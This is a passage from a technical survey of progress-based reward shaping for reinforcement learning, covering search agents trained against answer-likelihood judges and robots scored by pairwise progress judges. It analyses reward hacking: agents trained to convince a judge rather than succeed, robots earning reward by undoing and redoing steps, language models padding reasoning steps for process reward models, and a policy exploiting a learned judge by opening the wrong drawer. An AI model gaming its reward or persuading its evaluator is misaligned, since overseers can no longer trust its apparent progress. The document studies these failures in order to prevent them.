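The upper line averages over the actions that the policy may choose, and the lower line over the responses that the environment may give. Subtracting V(s) from both sides of the lower line gives the expected progress reward for an action:

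E[V(s′) − V(s) | s, a] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The expected progress from an action is its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Averaging this over the policy's own choices gives V(s) − V(s) = 0, so the expected progress per step is zero in every state.

Suppose a search agent has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly. With probability 0.75 it searches again, after which its chance is 0.6 on average, and with probability 0.25 it answers at once, with a chance of 0.2. The weighted average must equal the original chance, and 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Searching has an advantage of +0.1 and answering at once has an advantage of −0.3. But the reward for a particular search also depends on luck. If half of all searches return a useful page and raise the chance to 0.9, and the other half return a useless page and lower it to 0.3, the same decision earns either +0.4 or −0.2, which averages to +0.1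 over many searches.

At the end of the attempt V is 1 or 0, so the progress rewards add up to

1 − V(s₀) after a success, and −V(s₀) after a failure.

A success occurs with probability V(s₀) and earns a total of 1 − V(s₀), while a failure earns −V(s₀). The average total is therefore V(s₀)(1 − V(s₀)) − (1 − V(s₀))V(s₀) = 0, whether the policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. The total measures how an attempt compared with what the policy usually achieves, not how good the agent is. A success earns 0.05 if the policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 5 per cent of the time.

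### When training moves the policy away from V

Training changes the policy, and V then describes an agent that no longer exists. Call the old policy's chance of success V_old and the new one's V_new. If the designer keeps using V_old, a success still earns 1 − V_old(s₀) and a failure −V_old(s₀), but successes now occur with probability V_new(s₀). The average total becomes

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀),

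which is exactly the improvement since the estimate was made. If the old policy succeeded 30 per cent of the time and the new one succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the average attempt earns 0.2.

The totals remain accurate, but the rewards for single steps can be misleading. Suppose the old policy rarely found anything in long documents, so opening one lowered its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2. The new policy has learned to read them, so the same action raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.7. The old estimate gives this useful action a reward of −0.1 instead of +0.2.

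How much damage this does depends on how the training method uses the rewards. If it credits each action with all the rewards that follow, and the last value is the real outcome, the sum from step t onwards is

outcome − Φ(sₜ).

When a method credits an action with its own reward and all later ones, the total is the final outcome minus the value of Φ before the action. That value was fixed before the agent chose its action, so an error in it adds noise but doesn't favour one action over another on average. In the example, a success after opening the document earns −0.1 for that step and 0.8 for the rest, a total of 0.7. Crediting an action only with its own reward greatly reduces the noise, but an error in the next value of Φ then directly changes the credit. Many methods compromise by giving later rewards progressively less weight.

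*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of how to train reasoning models, cites a finding that shaping rewards with another policy's value function is harmful. A designer can reduce the problem by refitting the estimate of success as the agent improves, but each refit requires generating new attempts.

### Why the last value decides what the agent is paid for

Suppose a judge rates an agent's chance of success at 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. The agent submits its work, and a test shows that it has failed. With an anchored potential, the last value is 0:

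(0.6 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.9) = −0.3.

Without anchoring, the sum stops at the judge's last estimate, so the failed attempt earns 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, nearly as much as the +0.7 for an anchored success from the same start. An agent that found no answer and admitted it, lowering the judge's estimate to 0.1, would get −0.2. The unanchored reward therefore trains the agent to convince the judge. This is a particular danger with language models because the agent writes much of the transcript that the judge reads.

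Adding an outcome reward of 1 for success doesn't fully solve the problem if the judge's last estimate still counts toward the total reward. Unequal terminal potentials can outweigh the real reward, as in the example from Grześ, so a showy way of working can earn more reward than a careful one that succeeds more often.

Anchoring corrects the total, but not the credit for each step. In the failed attempt above, the steps earned +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9, so only submitting the work is penalized, even if the agent's mistake was to mix up two people with the same name in the first step.

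Anchored progress rewards are therefore useful only if the training method uses the rewards for individual steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the attempts start from the same state, so subtracting the average removes Φ(s₀). If GRPO receives only the anchored totals, it trains the model exactly as it would with the outcome reward.

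### Rerunning the answer generator after each search

Search agents are a convenient test because the trainer has a reference answer for every question. Two designs from 2026 use this answer in different ways to measure the effect of each search. Both report exact match, the percentage of questions for which the agent's answer matches a reference answer, apart from formatting.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, split the agent into a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which reads them and writes the answer. In their system, DAC, the generator may decline to answer if the documents seem insufficient. The searcher scores 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator answers, and 0 otherwise. The documents normally count as sufficient if one of them contains the reference answer.

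After each search during training, the generator runs again on all the documents collected so far. The searcher's reward for that search is the new score minus the previous one, so it can only be +1, 0 or −1. If the score starts at 0 and is 0, 1 and 1 after three searches, the second search earns the whole reward. If a search distracts the generator so much that it declines to answer and the score falls from 1 to 0, that search earns −1. A later search that brings the score back to 1 earns +1.

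This score measures what would happen if searching stopped now, whereas a true success potential also accounts for future searches. For a question about the birthplace of a film's director, the first search might find the director's name and the second the birthplace. A success potential should rise after each search, but DAC's score probably stays at 0 until the second. Park and colleagues train the searcher with PPO, which passes most of a later reward back to earlier actions, so the first search can still get credit.

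The rewards sum to the last score minus the first, and the last score includes a check of the retrieved documents against the reference answer. The total is therefore tied to how well the searcher did its part, but not to whether the final answer is correct. This is deliberate, since a searcher that found the right document shouldn't lose its reward because the generator misread it. The check is crude, because a document can contain the right words by accident or support the answer in other words.

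With the model Qwen2.5-7B, DAC averaged 42.3 per cent over seven question sets, compared with 40.3 per cent for the best competing method. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 47.2 and 45.6 per cent. Both the searcher and the generator improved. With Qwen2.5-7B, DAC found sufficient evidence for 58.2 per cent of questions, compared with 54.3 per cent for Search-R1, an agent trained on final outcomes.

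These gains come from the whole system. Park and colleagues removed several parts one at a time, but never the reward for changes in the score. With Qwen3-8B, rewarding the searcher for sufficient evidence alone, whether or not the generator declined to answer, lowered performance by 2.2 points. Leaving out training examples that mixed irrelevant documents with sufficient ones caused the largest drop, 2.6 points. Without those examples, the generator declined too often, which also left some good searches unrewarded because the generator helps determine the searcher's score.

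### TreeHCA and the likelihood of the reference answer

A cheaper measurement doesn't require the agent to write an answer at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, so a trainer can append the reference answer to the transcript and read off how probable the model finds it. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, do this before and after each turn. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, the score of a turn is

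δ = ℓ(after) − ℓ(before).

These scores telescope, but to a log ratio. For a reference answer with J tokens and total probability p, they add up to

(1/J) log(p_end / p_start).

If the probability of a four-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.16, the sum is (log 16)/4, or about 0.69. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0016 gives the same sum, although the agent is still very unlikely to give that answer. The sum therefore can't be used in place of a success rate, unlike 1 − V(s₀) and −V(s₀). The probability of one wording can also be low when the agent is about to give the right answer in different words.

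Mukherjee and colleagues use δ as a substitute for log Q − log V, the log of the factor by which a decision changes the chance of success. Even with exact probabilities, this log ratio behaves differently from a plain difference in probability. A verified failure has a success probability of 0, whose log is minus infinity, so a log potential can't be anchored at the true chance of success. The changes in log probability also don't average to zero. If a search moves the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the average change in probability is zero, but the average change in its log is about −0.51.

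TreeHCA avoids these difficulties because it uses δ to decide where the agent should try something else, and never as a reward. In the experiments with Qwen3 models, the agent first makes ten complete attempts at a question. The program then looks for turns with a δ below −0.14, meaning the typical token of the reference answer became at least 13 per cent less probable. It goes back to the state before such a turn, lets the agent produce two alternative turns, and continues one of them to the end. The program is more likely to choose the alternative with the higher δ. The original attempt stays in the data, so the attempts form a tree.

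All the credit in this tree comes from verified outcomes. Each finished branch gets a signal based on whether its answer was right, and an earlier turn's signal is a weighted average over the branches that follow from it. Because the program is more likely to pick alternatives with a high δ, a simple average would make the earlier turn look better than it is. TreeHCA compensates by giving those branches less weight. Suppose the policy would choose two alternatives equally often, but the program picks them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Weights of 2 and 2/3 make them count equally, since 1/4 × 2 and 3/4 × 2/3 are both 1/2. The correction is exact in this idealized case but only approximate in the real tree, which mixes original turns with selected ones.

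One training question was which team the basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA final. After three searches, one branch ended with the wrong answer, the San Antonio Spurs. Another branch included one more search and ended with the correct answer, the Oklahoma City Thunder. The decision to search again gets the credit for the success, while the three earlier searches get a mixture of both results. If every branch had failed, none of the turns would have received any signal, even if some had brought the agent closer to the answer.

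With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, TreeHCA averaged 44.9 per cent over the seven question sets, compared with 44.3 per cent for HCAPO, which also estimates how much each action contributed to the outcome. With Qwen3-8B, TreeHCA reached 50.25 per cent on questions that need several facts and 58.75 per cent on simpler ones, beating the best competitor by 1.63 and 0.81 points. DAC's results aren't directly comparable because the training questions, search limits and averages differ. Training with TreeHCA took about 10 per cent longer than with AT²PO, a similar tree method.

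The margins are small relative to the variation between training runs. Over three runs on the harder questions, the standard deviation was 1.27 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.75 for Qwen3-4B. The evidence for the method's separate parts is even weaker. Replacing TreeHCA's credit assignment with AT²PO's lowered the score on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, from 51.76 to 49.60, but each version ran only once. Repeated runs of the full method on HotpotQA with the same model had a standard deviation of 2.30 points.

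### Paying for changes in likelihood

Other search agents do receive the change in the reference answer's likelihood as a reward. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives this reward for every turn before the answer and adds a separate reward for the answer. *CIGPO* (2026) does the same with a frozen model as the judge. These rewards let the agent learn even when all its attempts at a question fail. The agent also receives them for good evidence that precedes a wrong answer, so the sum of the turn rewards isn't tied to whether the final answer is correct. A judge that has the reference answer is harder to fool than one that only reads the transcript, but an agent might still gain reward by listing many possible answers, one of which is correct.

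Wang and colleagues also standardize the turn rewards by subtracting the average over the group of attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardized rewards no longer telescope. If the average gain is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a turn that changes nothing receives (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4, so each such turn lowers the agent's total reward. If the average gain is negative, a turn that changes nothing receives a positive reward.

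In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of rewards for changes in likelihood. They trained Qwen3-4B on long research tasks with up to 60 tool calls and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of documents. When trained with GRPO on outcomes alone, the agent answered 30.0 per cent of the questions correctly. Adding rewards for the plain change in log-likelihood raised this to 32.4 per cent.

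The agent did better with a different potential, reaching 35.5 per cent. Tao and colleagues measure how far the average log-probability of the reference answer is below zero, its highest possible value, and reward the agent for the proportion of this gap that it closes. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. Each version ran only once, so the differences are a rough guide.

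TRACE gives the turn rewards a modest weight relative to the outcome reward; a larger weight lowered the score to 31.1 per cent. Each turn receives a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two turns, because a search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more likely only when the agent opens one. With this averaging, the rewards no longer telescope exactly. The longest window tested lowered the score to 28.9 per cent, below training on outcomes alone. Replacing the frozen judge with a copy of the model from later in training made little difference (36.1 per cent against 35.6). An outdated judge probably matters less here than for a success potential, since the judge only measures how strongly the transcript points to the answer and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next.

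*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) keeps to the conditions of the 1999 theorem. Its potential is the log-probability that an earlier copy of the agent would give one of the accepted answers. In the proof, this potential is zero at the end of every attempt. If it starts at −4 and rises to −2 and then −1, the rewards are +2, +1 and, for the last turn, +1. If it instead falls to −5 and then −6, the rewards are −1, −1 and +6. The rewards total 4 in both attempts, so only the outcome reward separates success from failure.

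In Xie and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, TIPS raised the average exact match over seven question sets from 37.3 per cent with ordinary PPO to 41.7. Park and colleagues later trained the same model with the TIPS code and got 38.2 per cent, compared with 38.5 for PPO rewarded only for outcomes. With Qwen3-8B, TIPS got 40.9 and PPO 41.5. Park and colleagues were testing TIPS as a competitor to their own method, but they used the published code and the settings that Xie and colleagues had found best.

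## Judges that compare two observations, and how undoing and redoing a step can pay

The rewards for search agents were mostly differences between successive scores of one transcript, so they added up to the last score minus the first unless the designer rescaled or averaged them afterwards. A pairwise judge compares two observations without scoring either one, so its rewards need not add up this way. Its ratings for pushing a peg in and pulling it out may not cancel, and if they sum to more than zero, an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the two steps.

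### The additivity condition

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses progress judges to evaluate robots from video, not to train them, so as to measure more than the success rate. A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores the steps of an attempt. One test compared two robot policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, on a simulated task of putting coloured blocks in order. By the judge's estimates, π0 finished 8 per cent of its attempts and got at least three quarters of the way in 40 per cent, while OpenVLA-OFT finished none and got that far in 6 per cent.

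Let S(a, b) be the progress that a judge sees from observation a to observation b. Ji and colleagues require that, for any three observations,

S(a, c) = S(a, b) + S(b, c).

The progress over a long stretch must equal the sum of the progress over its parts, wherever the stretch is divided, so S(a, c) = S(a, b) + S(b, c) for any observations a, b and c. If all three observations are the same, this condition becomes S(a, a) = 2S(a, a), so standing still must score zero. If c is the same as a, it becomes 0 = S(a, b) + S(b, a), so undoing a step must subtract exactly what the step added.

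A judge that gives each observation one number and subtracts always meets the condition, and Ji and colleagues prove that every judge that meets it can be written this way. If r is any fixed observation and Φ(x) = S(r, x), additivity gives S(r, b) = S(r, a) + S(a, b), so S(a, b) = Φ(b) − Φ(a). If even one set of three observations violates the condition, then no potential can reproduce the judge's scores.

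A violation also makes the total reward depend on how often the judge compares observations. Suppose it gives +0.3 for moving a peg from above the hole to halfway in, but +0.2 for each half of that movement. The same movement might then receive 0.3 if the program compares frames once per second and 0.4 if it compares them twice per second.

Ji and colleagues argue that pairwise judges generally fail the condition because they score each pair separately. They write that violations are common in such models, but their argument is about what the method guarantees, and they did not measure how often violations occur or how large they are.

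Ji and colleagues have a different objection to goal-image judges, which score how closely the current picture resembles a picture of the finished task. Two states can be equally good for the task but look different. A robot may hold an object securely with its wrist turned either way, but only one of the two grasps matches the goal picture. In an insertion task, the hole hides more of the peg as the peg goes deeper, so the resemblance can fall while the task progresses. Ji and colleagues count this as a failure of consistency, since equal states should have equal progress. But such a judge still gives every picture one number, so its differences add up and the equation holds. An agent that returns to the same picture gains no net reward. It can gain once by finishing in the pose that resembles the goal picture, but it can't collect that gain repeatedly.

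### What a round trip can earn

Suppose a pairwise judge gives +0.2 when the arm pushes the peg into the mouth of the hole and −0.12 when the arm pulls it out again, so each round trip earns 0.08. Suppose also that finishing the insertion from the same starting point would earn 0.6 in progress rewards and an outcome reward of 1, and would end the episode. Without discounting, 20 round trips earn as much as finishing, and a 100-step episode allows 50 round trips, which earn 4.0 in total.

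The agent can earn more by combining the two. It can make 45 round trips in 90 steps, earning 3.6, and then insert the peg in the last ten steps for another 1.6. This policy succeeds every time, so a designer who watches only the success rate would miss the problem, though they might notice that the robot is slow.

Discounting limits the profit without removing it. With γ = 0.99, endless round trips are worth

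(0.2 − 0.99 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 4.1,

which is still far more than finishing. With γ = 0.9 they are worth only about 0.5, and a success within a few steps is worth more.

If a designer removes negative rewards, for example because the judge raises many false alarms about setbacks, the round trip earns the full 0.2, and eight round trips match the value of finishing. The bicycle's reward had the same flaw, since it rewarded approaching the goal and did not penalize turning away. *Dejavu* (2025), a method for robots that learn from stored experience, includes a term that rewards only positive progress towards a retrieved picture. On its own, that term would reward moving away and coming back. The full reward also includes terms for motion, idling and time, which the designers added because an agent could otherwise hold a similar-looking pose and vibrate in place.

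Real judges respond differently to advances and setbacks. All seven general-purpose models that Liang and colleagues tested on pairs of neighbouring frames caught advances more often than setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 92 per cent of advances and 36 per cent of setbacks. Nine in ten changes in the videos were advances, so a model that leans towards reporting progress loses little accuracy overall.

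Suppose the reward were +0.2 when GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified an advance, −0.2 when it correctly identified a setback, and 0 when it missed either. The average reward would then be 0.184 for an advance and −0.071 for a setback, a net gain of about 0.11 per round trip. The real figure could be quite different, because the setbacks in those videos were mostly failed attempts and drops, not the advances run backwards. The imbalance isn't inevitable, since the 3-billion-parameter judge from *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which estimates progress by chaining comparisons, caught 41 per cent of the advances and 40 per cent of the setbacks.

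### A loop that pays although every pair is symmetric

Making each step back cost as much as the same step forward does not solve the problem. Take three positions of the peg: above the hole (a), just inside it (b) and halfway in (c). Suppose the judge gives these scores:

| Step | Score | Reverse step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | +0.2 | b to a | −0.2 |
| b to c | +0.2 | c to b | −0.2 |
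| a to c | +0.3 | c to a | −0.3 |

Every pair is symmetric, but an arm that goes in by two small moves and comes out by one large move still gains 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 per loop. This happens because S is not additive; S(a, c) is 0.3, while S(a, b) + S(b, c) is 0.4.

Scores like these could easily arise if a judge understates large changes, for example because its scale has a fixed top and bottom. An agent would then gain reward by advancing in many small steps and losing all that progress at once, such as by dropping the peg. A judge that overstates large changes would reward going around the loop the other way, with one large step forward and several small steps back.

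### Why only differences of a potential are safe from loops

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, give a short proof that covers every loop, whatever its length. Their method trains agents that work through a series of images, and a program measures the agent's progress as a number between 0 and 1. Let F(x, y) be the reward for a step that takes progress from x to y. They prove that F is loop-neutral, so that every path back to its start earns zero, exactly when there is a function h such that

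F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

If F has this form, the sum over a loop telescopes to h(start) − h(start) = 0. For the other direction, assume that F is loop-neutral and define h(x) = F(0, x). Three loops are enough:

- The loop 0 → 0 gives F(0, 0) = 0.
- The loop 0 → x → 0 gives h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- The loop 0 → x → y → 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

The argument also works when x and y are observations instead of numbers, with any fixed observation in place of 0, and h is then the potential Φ. So additivity, loop-neutrality and being a difference of potentials are equivalent.

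The proof assumes that the agent can go from any state to any other in one step, which a robot can't do. A small change removes this assumption, provided the agent can reach every state from every other by some route. We define Φ(x) as the total reward along a route from a fixed starting state to x. Any two routes to x must have the same total, because adding the same return route to each makes two loops, and the rewards around each loop must sum to zero. The reward for a step is then the difference in Φ between its ends, as before.

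So only loops that the agent can travel matter. In the example with three positions, if the arm can move only between neighbouring positions, it never makes the step from c to a, and the symmetric scores are harmless. A faster arm, or a longer interval between pictures, makes the loop possible again.

These sums are undiscounted. With γ below 1, the safe form is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), as in the 1999 theorem.

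A judge that uses the whole video so far can also reward undoing and redoing a step. Ji and colleagues allow the potential to depend on the history of observations and actions, so a peg that the robot has inserted, removed and inserted again counts as a different state from a peg inserted once. If the potential is higher the second time, the round trip earns a net reward even though the rewards telescope. The total is still the last value minus the first, so with a potential between 0 and 1, these gains can't add up to more than 1 in an episode, whereas the pairwise judge in the first example has no such limit.

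### Four ways to repair a pairwise judge

The four repairs below change what the agent can earn from the two loops described above:

| Repair | Two positions (+0.2, −0.12) | Three positions (+0.2, +0.2, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.08 every time | +0.1 every time |
| Averaging both orders | 0 | +0.1 every time |
| Comparing with a fixed reference | 0 | 0 |
| Fitting one potential | 0 | 0 |
| Paying only for a new best | +0.2 once | +0.4 once |

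**Averaging both orders.** The program asks the judge about each pair twice, once in each order, and uses

[S(a, b) − S(b, a)] / 2.

In the first example, the averaged score is (0.2 + 0.12)/2 = 0.16 for the step and −0.16 for its reverse. Averaging also stops any constant bias from building up over many steps, because the bias enters both scores equally and cancels. It requires twice as many queries. It does not remove longer loops, since the scores in the second example are already symmetric and averaging leaves them unchanged.

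**Comparing with a fixed reference.** The program compares every observation with the same picture r, such as the first frame of the attempt, and gives a reward of S(r, b) − S(r, a) for a step from a to b. This turns the pairwise judge into a potential by the same construction as in the proof, so no loop gives a net reward. The program must store each score and use it for both the end of one step and the start of the next. If it queries the judge again each time and the answers vary, the middle terms cancel only on average.

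The choice of reference determines how much reward each step earns. With position a as the reference, the potentials in the second example are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so the step from a to b earns 0.2 and the step from b to c earns only 0.1. With c as the reference, the two rewards are swapped. If the reference shows the peg on the table, the score from a judge that compresses large changes will barely change over the last few millimetres of an insertion. Comparing every frame with a fixed reference also loses the main advantage of pairwise judging, which is that neighbouring frames are easy to compare. Using a picture of the finished task as the reference brings back the problems with hidden pegs and turned wrists.

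**Fitting one potential to many comparisons.** This repair keeps the comparisons between neighbouring frames but looks for the single set of numbers that agrees with them best. One common choice is to minimize the sum of

[Φ(b) − Φ(a) − S(a, b)]²

over all the pairs that the judge has scored. With Φ(a) fixed at 0, the best fit in the second example is Φ(b) = 1/6 and Φ(c) = 1/3. The two steps in now earn 0.167 each and the step out costs 0.333. The fit has spread the surplus of 0.1 evenly over the three comparisons, changing each by 0.033. The size of these corrections is itself useful, because it shows how inconsistent the judge was.

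Some judges report only which of two observations is better. Designers often fit a potential to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one item wins depends on the difference between their values. Liang and colleagues caution that the resulting values are meaningful only as a ranking. The rewards around a loop still sum to zero, but a reward of 0.2 in one part of the task may not represent the same amount of progress as 0.2 in another.

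In practice, Φ is usually a neural network that gives each observation a number. Differences between these numbers are loop-neutral however badly the network has learned. Chen and colleagues add that if every value of a potential is within ε of the truth, the total for an episode is within 2ε of its true value, regardless of the number of steps. The bound is small only if the first and last values are accurate. If a judge consistently mistakes the wrong drawer for the right one, its comparisons may fit a potential perfectly, and the agent earns the full progress reward for opening the wrong drawer. Only checking the real outcome can correct that. Refitting the network during training also brings back the need to rescore stored steps with one version of the potential.

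**Rewarding only a new best value.** The program records the highest value so far in the episode and rewards only the amount by which a new value exceeds it. An agent that pulls the peg out and pushes it back in to the same depth gets no reward for the second insertion. With a pairwise judge, the program can store the best observation so far and compare each new one with it.

This rule needs no penalty for steps back, so the agent loses no reward for a setback, whether it is real or a false alarm. Ji and colleagues compare two sequences of progress values that illustrate this, though for a different purpose. One is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The new-best rule gives both a total reward of 1, although the first robot lost all its progress and the second recovered. For such cases, Ji and colleagues propose averaging how far the robot is below its best value so far, which gives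 0.6 for the first sequence and 0.2 for the second.

A robot can reach a high estimate of progress and still fail. In 50 simulated attempts by OpenVLA-OFT to place bread in a basket, the judge's highest estimate averaged 93 per cent, but only one attempt reached full progress. A new-best reward would have given OpenVLA-OFT almost as much as a robot that always succeeded. The agent also keeps any reward it gets from the judge's overestimates. If the estimates for a motionless peg vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the highest value soon approaches 0.6, and the agent is rewarded for the increase.

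### What RoboPulse measures

To compare judges, Ji and colleagues built RoboPulse, a set of 1,800 pairs of observations from 1,622 recordings of 816 tasks. The recordings show real and simulated robots, a handheld gripper and human hands. For each pair, the judge must decide whether the second observation is further along in the task than the first. Half the pairs show progress and half show regression, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

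The RoboPulse annotators divided each recording into phases and kept only those where the work advanced steadily. They removed stretches where almost nothing changed, where the robot moved back and forth, or where they couldn't agree on a direction. A regression in RoboPulse is therefore a later frame of a good attempt followed by an earlier one.

Ji and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the size of the change. They divide a forward change by the distance that remains to the goal and a backward change by the distance already covered. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 is half of what remains, so it counts as 0.5. Changes up to a third count as small and those above two thirds as large. The accuracies were:

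| Judge | Small changes | Medium | Large | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| VLAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GVL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| CLIP, image similarity | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The first three are methods for judging robot progress, and CLIP is a model that measures how similar two images are. The general-purpose models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of them was much better than guessing on small changes, which matter most for rewarding single steps. Robo-Dopamine leads by a wide margin, but several researchers worked on both it and RoboPulse, and each judge received its inputs in its own format. When Ji and colleagues added moderate noise to the pictures,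 Robo-Dopamine's accuracy fell to 0.75.

A judge could score 1.00 on RoboPulse and still reward round trips, because the test counts only the sign of each answer. For example, a judge that gives +0.2 for a step and −0.12 for its reverse has both signs right, but each round trip adds 0.08 to the total reward.

The accuracy doesn't even show how the errors divide between advances and regressions, because it pools the two. One judge with an accuracy of 0.83 may correctly identify 83 per cent of advances and 83 per cent of regressions, while another may identify every advance but only 66 per cent of regressions. If every answer earned +0.2 or −0.2 according to its sign, undoing and redoing a step would earn an average of zero with the first judge and about 0.14 with the second.

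The scale used for sorting the pairs can give correct scores that don't cancel when a step is undone. The step from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as +0.5, but the step back counts as −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11. Using these numbers directly as rewards would give the agent about 0.39 for each round trip. Robo-Dopamine, which introduced the scale, converts the scores back into changes in overall progress when it chains them.

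The argument against pairwise judges is in some tension with Ji and colleagues' choice of Robo-Dopamine as the judge for their own evaluations, since Robo-Dopamine, like VLAC, returns comparisons. Their guarantee of additivity applies to the progress values that a program derives from the comparisons, once each observation has a single value, but not to the comparisons themselves.

### Evidence from trained agents

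The evidence that agents exploit pairwise judges by undoing and redoing a step is mostly theoretical. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues trained robots on the judges they tested, so neither could observe a robot learning to do this. The closest observed cases involve other kinds of reward.

The clearest example comes from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which trained agents in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The reward depends on several "needs" that grow over time and that the agent can satisfy, one of them by grasping an object. Some agents learned to pick up an object and drop it repeatedly. This was more common when the needs grew faster, occurring in none of 20 training runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 of 20 at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In recordings of agents trained at a rate of 1/20, picking up and dropping made up about half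 of all actions or more, while the need to open something stayed at its maximum.

This is also undoing and redoing for reward, but the repetition earns reward because the need returns, not because a judge scores the two directions differently. According to the paper, the habit was not the best policy under the reward, yet the agents learned it anyway. A theorem about optimal policies therefore doesn't rule out every bad habit that training can produce.

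*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes how a language model can raise its return by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps when a process reward model scores each step. It proposes two remedies, one of which limits the total by rewarding the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models changed how they divided up their work because the reward depended on it. They learned to split simple operations into many small steps when part of the reward was the share of correct steps, and they put the entire solution into one step under another scheme that divided the reward by the number of steps.

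Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, warn that a software agent can rerun the same test command several times to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated attempts at a fix. They add automatic checks for repetition and similar patterns, and these checks can only subtract reward.

Robots do exploit learned visual rewards, though the known case did not involve round trips. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned judge called Robometer as the reward. The policy came to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often, whereas training on the simulator's own success signal increased only the successes. The judge still separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose, so the two usual checks would not have revealed the problem. A loop-neutral reward would not have prevented it, because the policy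 could exploit the judge by opening the wrong drawer just once.

A measure that Ji and colleagues designed for evaluation would make round trips easier to spot. It divides the net progress of an attempt by the total size of all its rises and falls, then multiplies the result by the final progress. An attempt that rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 scores 1. If progress also rises and falls by 0.2 twenty times along the way, this adds 8 to the denominator, and the score drops to 0.9/8.9, or about 0.1, even though the attempt succeeds.

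## Robo-Dopamine: a robot reward built from before-and-after comparisons

*Robo-Dopamine*, published in December 2025, uses a program to combine a pairwise judge's answers into one estimate of progress for each moment of an attempt. The reward comes from changes in that estimate rather than from the judge's raw answers, so the agent cannot collect unlimited reward by undoing and redoing a step. The developers, from Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, also claim that the guarantee of the 1999 theorem applies to their reward. They presented the work at a computer-vision conference in 2026 under the title *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*.

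### The hop

The judge learns from videos of successful demonstrations. Annotators mark the key moments that divide each video into subtasks. A program then picks the same number of moments from each subtask and spaces their progress values evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose an arm takes 2 seconds to fetch a peg, 10 to align it and 3 to push it in. Each subtask counts for a third of the progress, and progress within a subtask rises in proportion to elapsed time, so the arm is at 0.5 after 5 seconds of alignment. Progress here means the share of the work done, not the probability of success.

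The judge does not predict the plain change in progress between two observations a and b. It predicts what the developers call a hop, on the relative scale that RoboPulse also uses to sort its pairs:

H(a, b) = [Φ(b) − Φ(a)] / [1 − Φ(a)] for a gain,

H(a, b) = [Φ(b) − Φ(a)] / Φ(a) for a loss.

Moving the peg from 0.4 to 0.7 progress covers half of what remained, so the hop is +0.5. Moving it back loses 0.3 of the 0.7 covered, so the hop is about −0.43.

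The judge is a vision-language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. It receives a description of the task, pictures of the start and the finished task, and before and after pictures from up to three cameras, two of which can be on the robot's wrists. It outputs a whole-number percentage between −100 and +100. The developers trained it on 35 million pairs from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and human hands. They balanced the pairs so that setbacks and large jumps were as common as small advances. They also varied the time between the two pictures so that the judge could not use it to infer progress. For a new task, they train the judge further on a single demonstration.

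### From hops to a potential

The chaining rule turns a hop back into a change in overall progress. If Φ is the estimate before the step, the estimate after it is

Φ + H(1 − Φ) for a positive hop, and Φ + HΦ for a negative one.

A positive hop H moves the estimate a fraction H of the way to 1, and a negative hop moves it a fraction |H| of the way to 0. Since |H| is never more than 1, the estimate stays between 0 and 1. Adding plain gains can push it outside that range. If a peg isn't moving but the judge wrongly reports a gain of 0.01 on each of 100 comparisons, the estimate goes from 0.4 to 1.4. With a hop of +0.01 each time, it rises to 0.78, which is still badly wrong but is a possible value.

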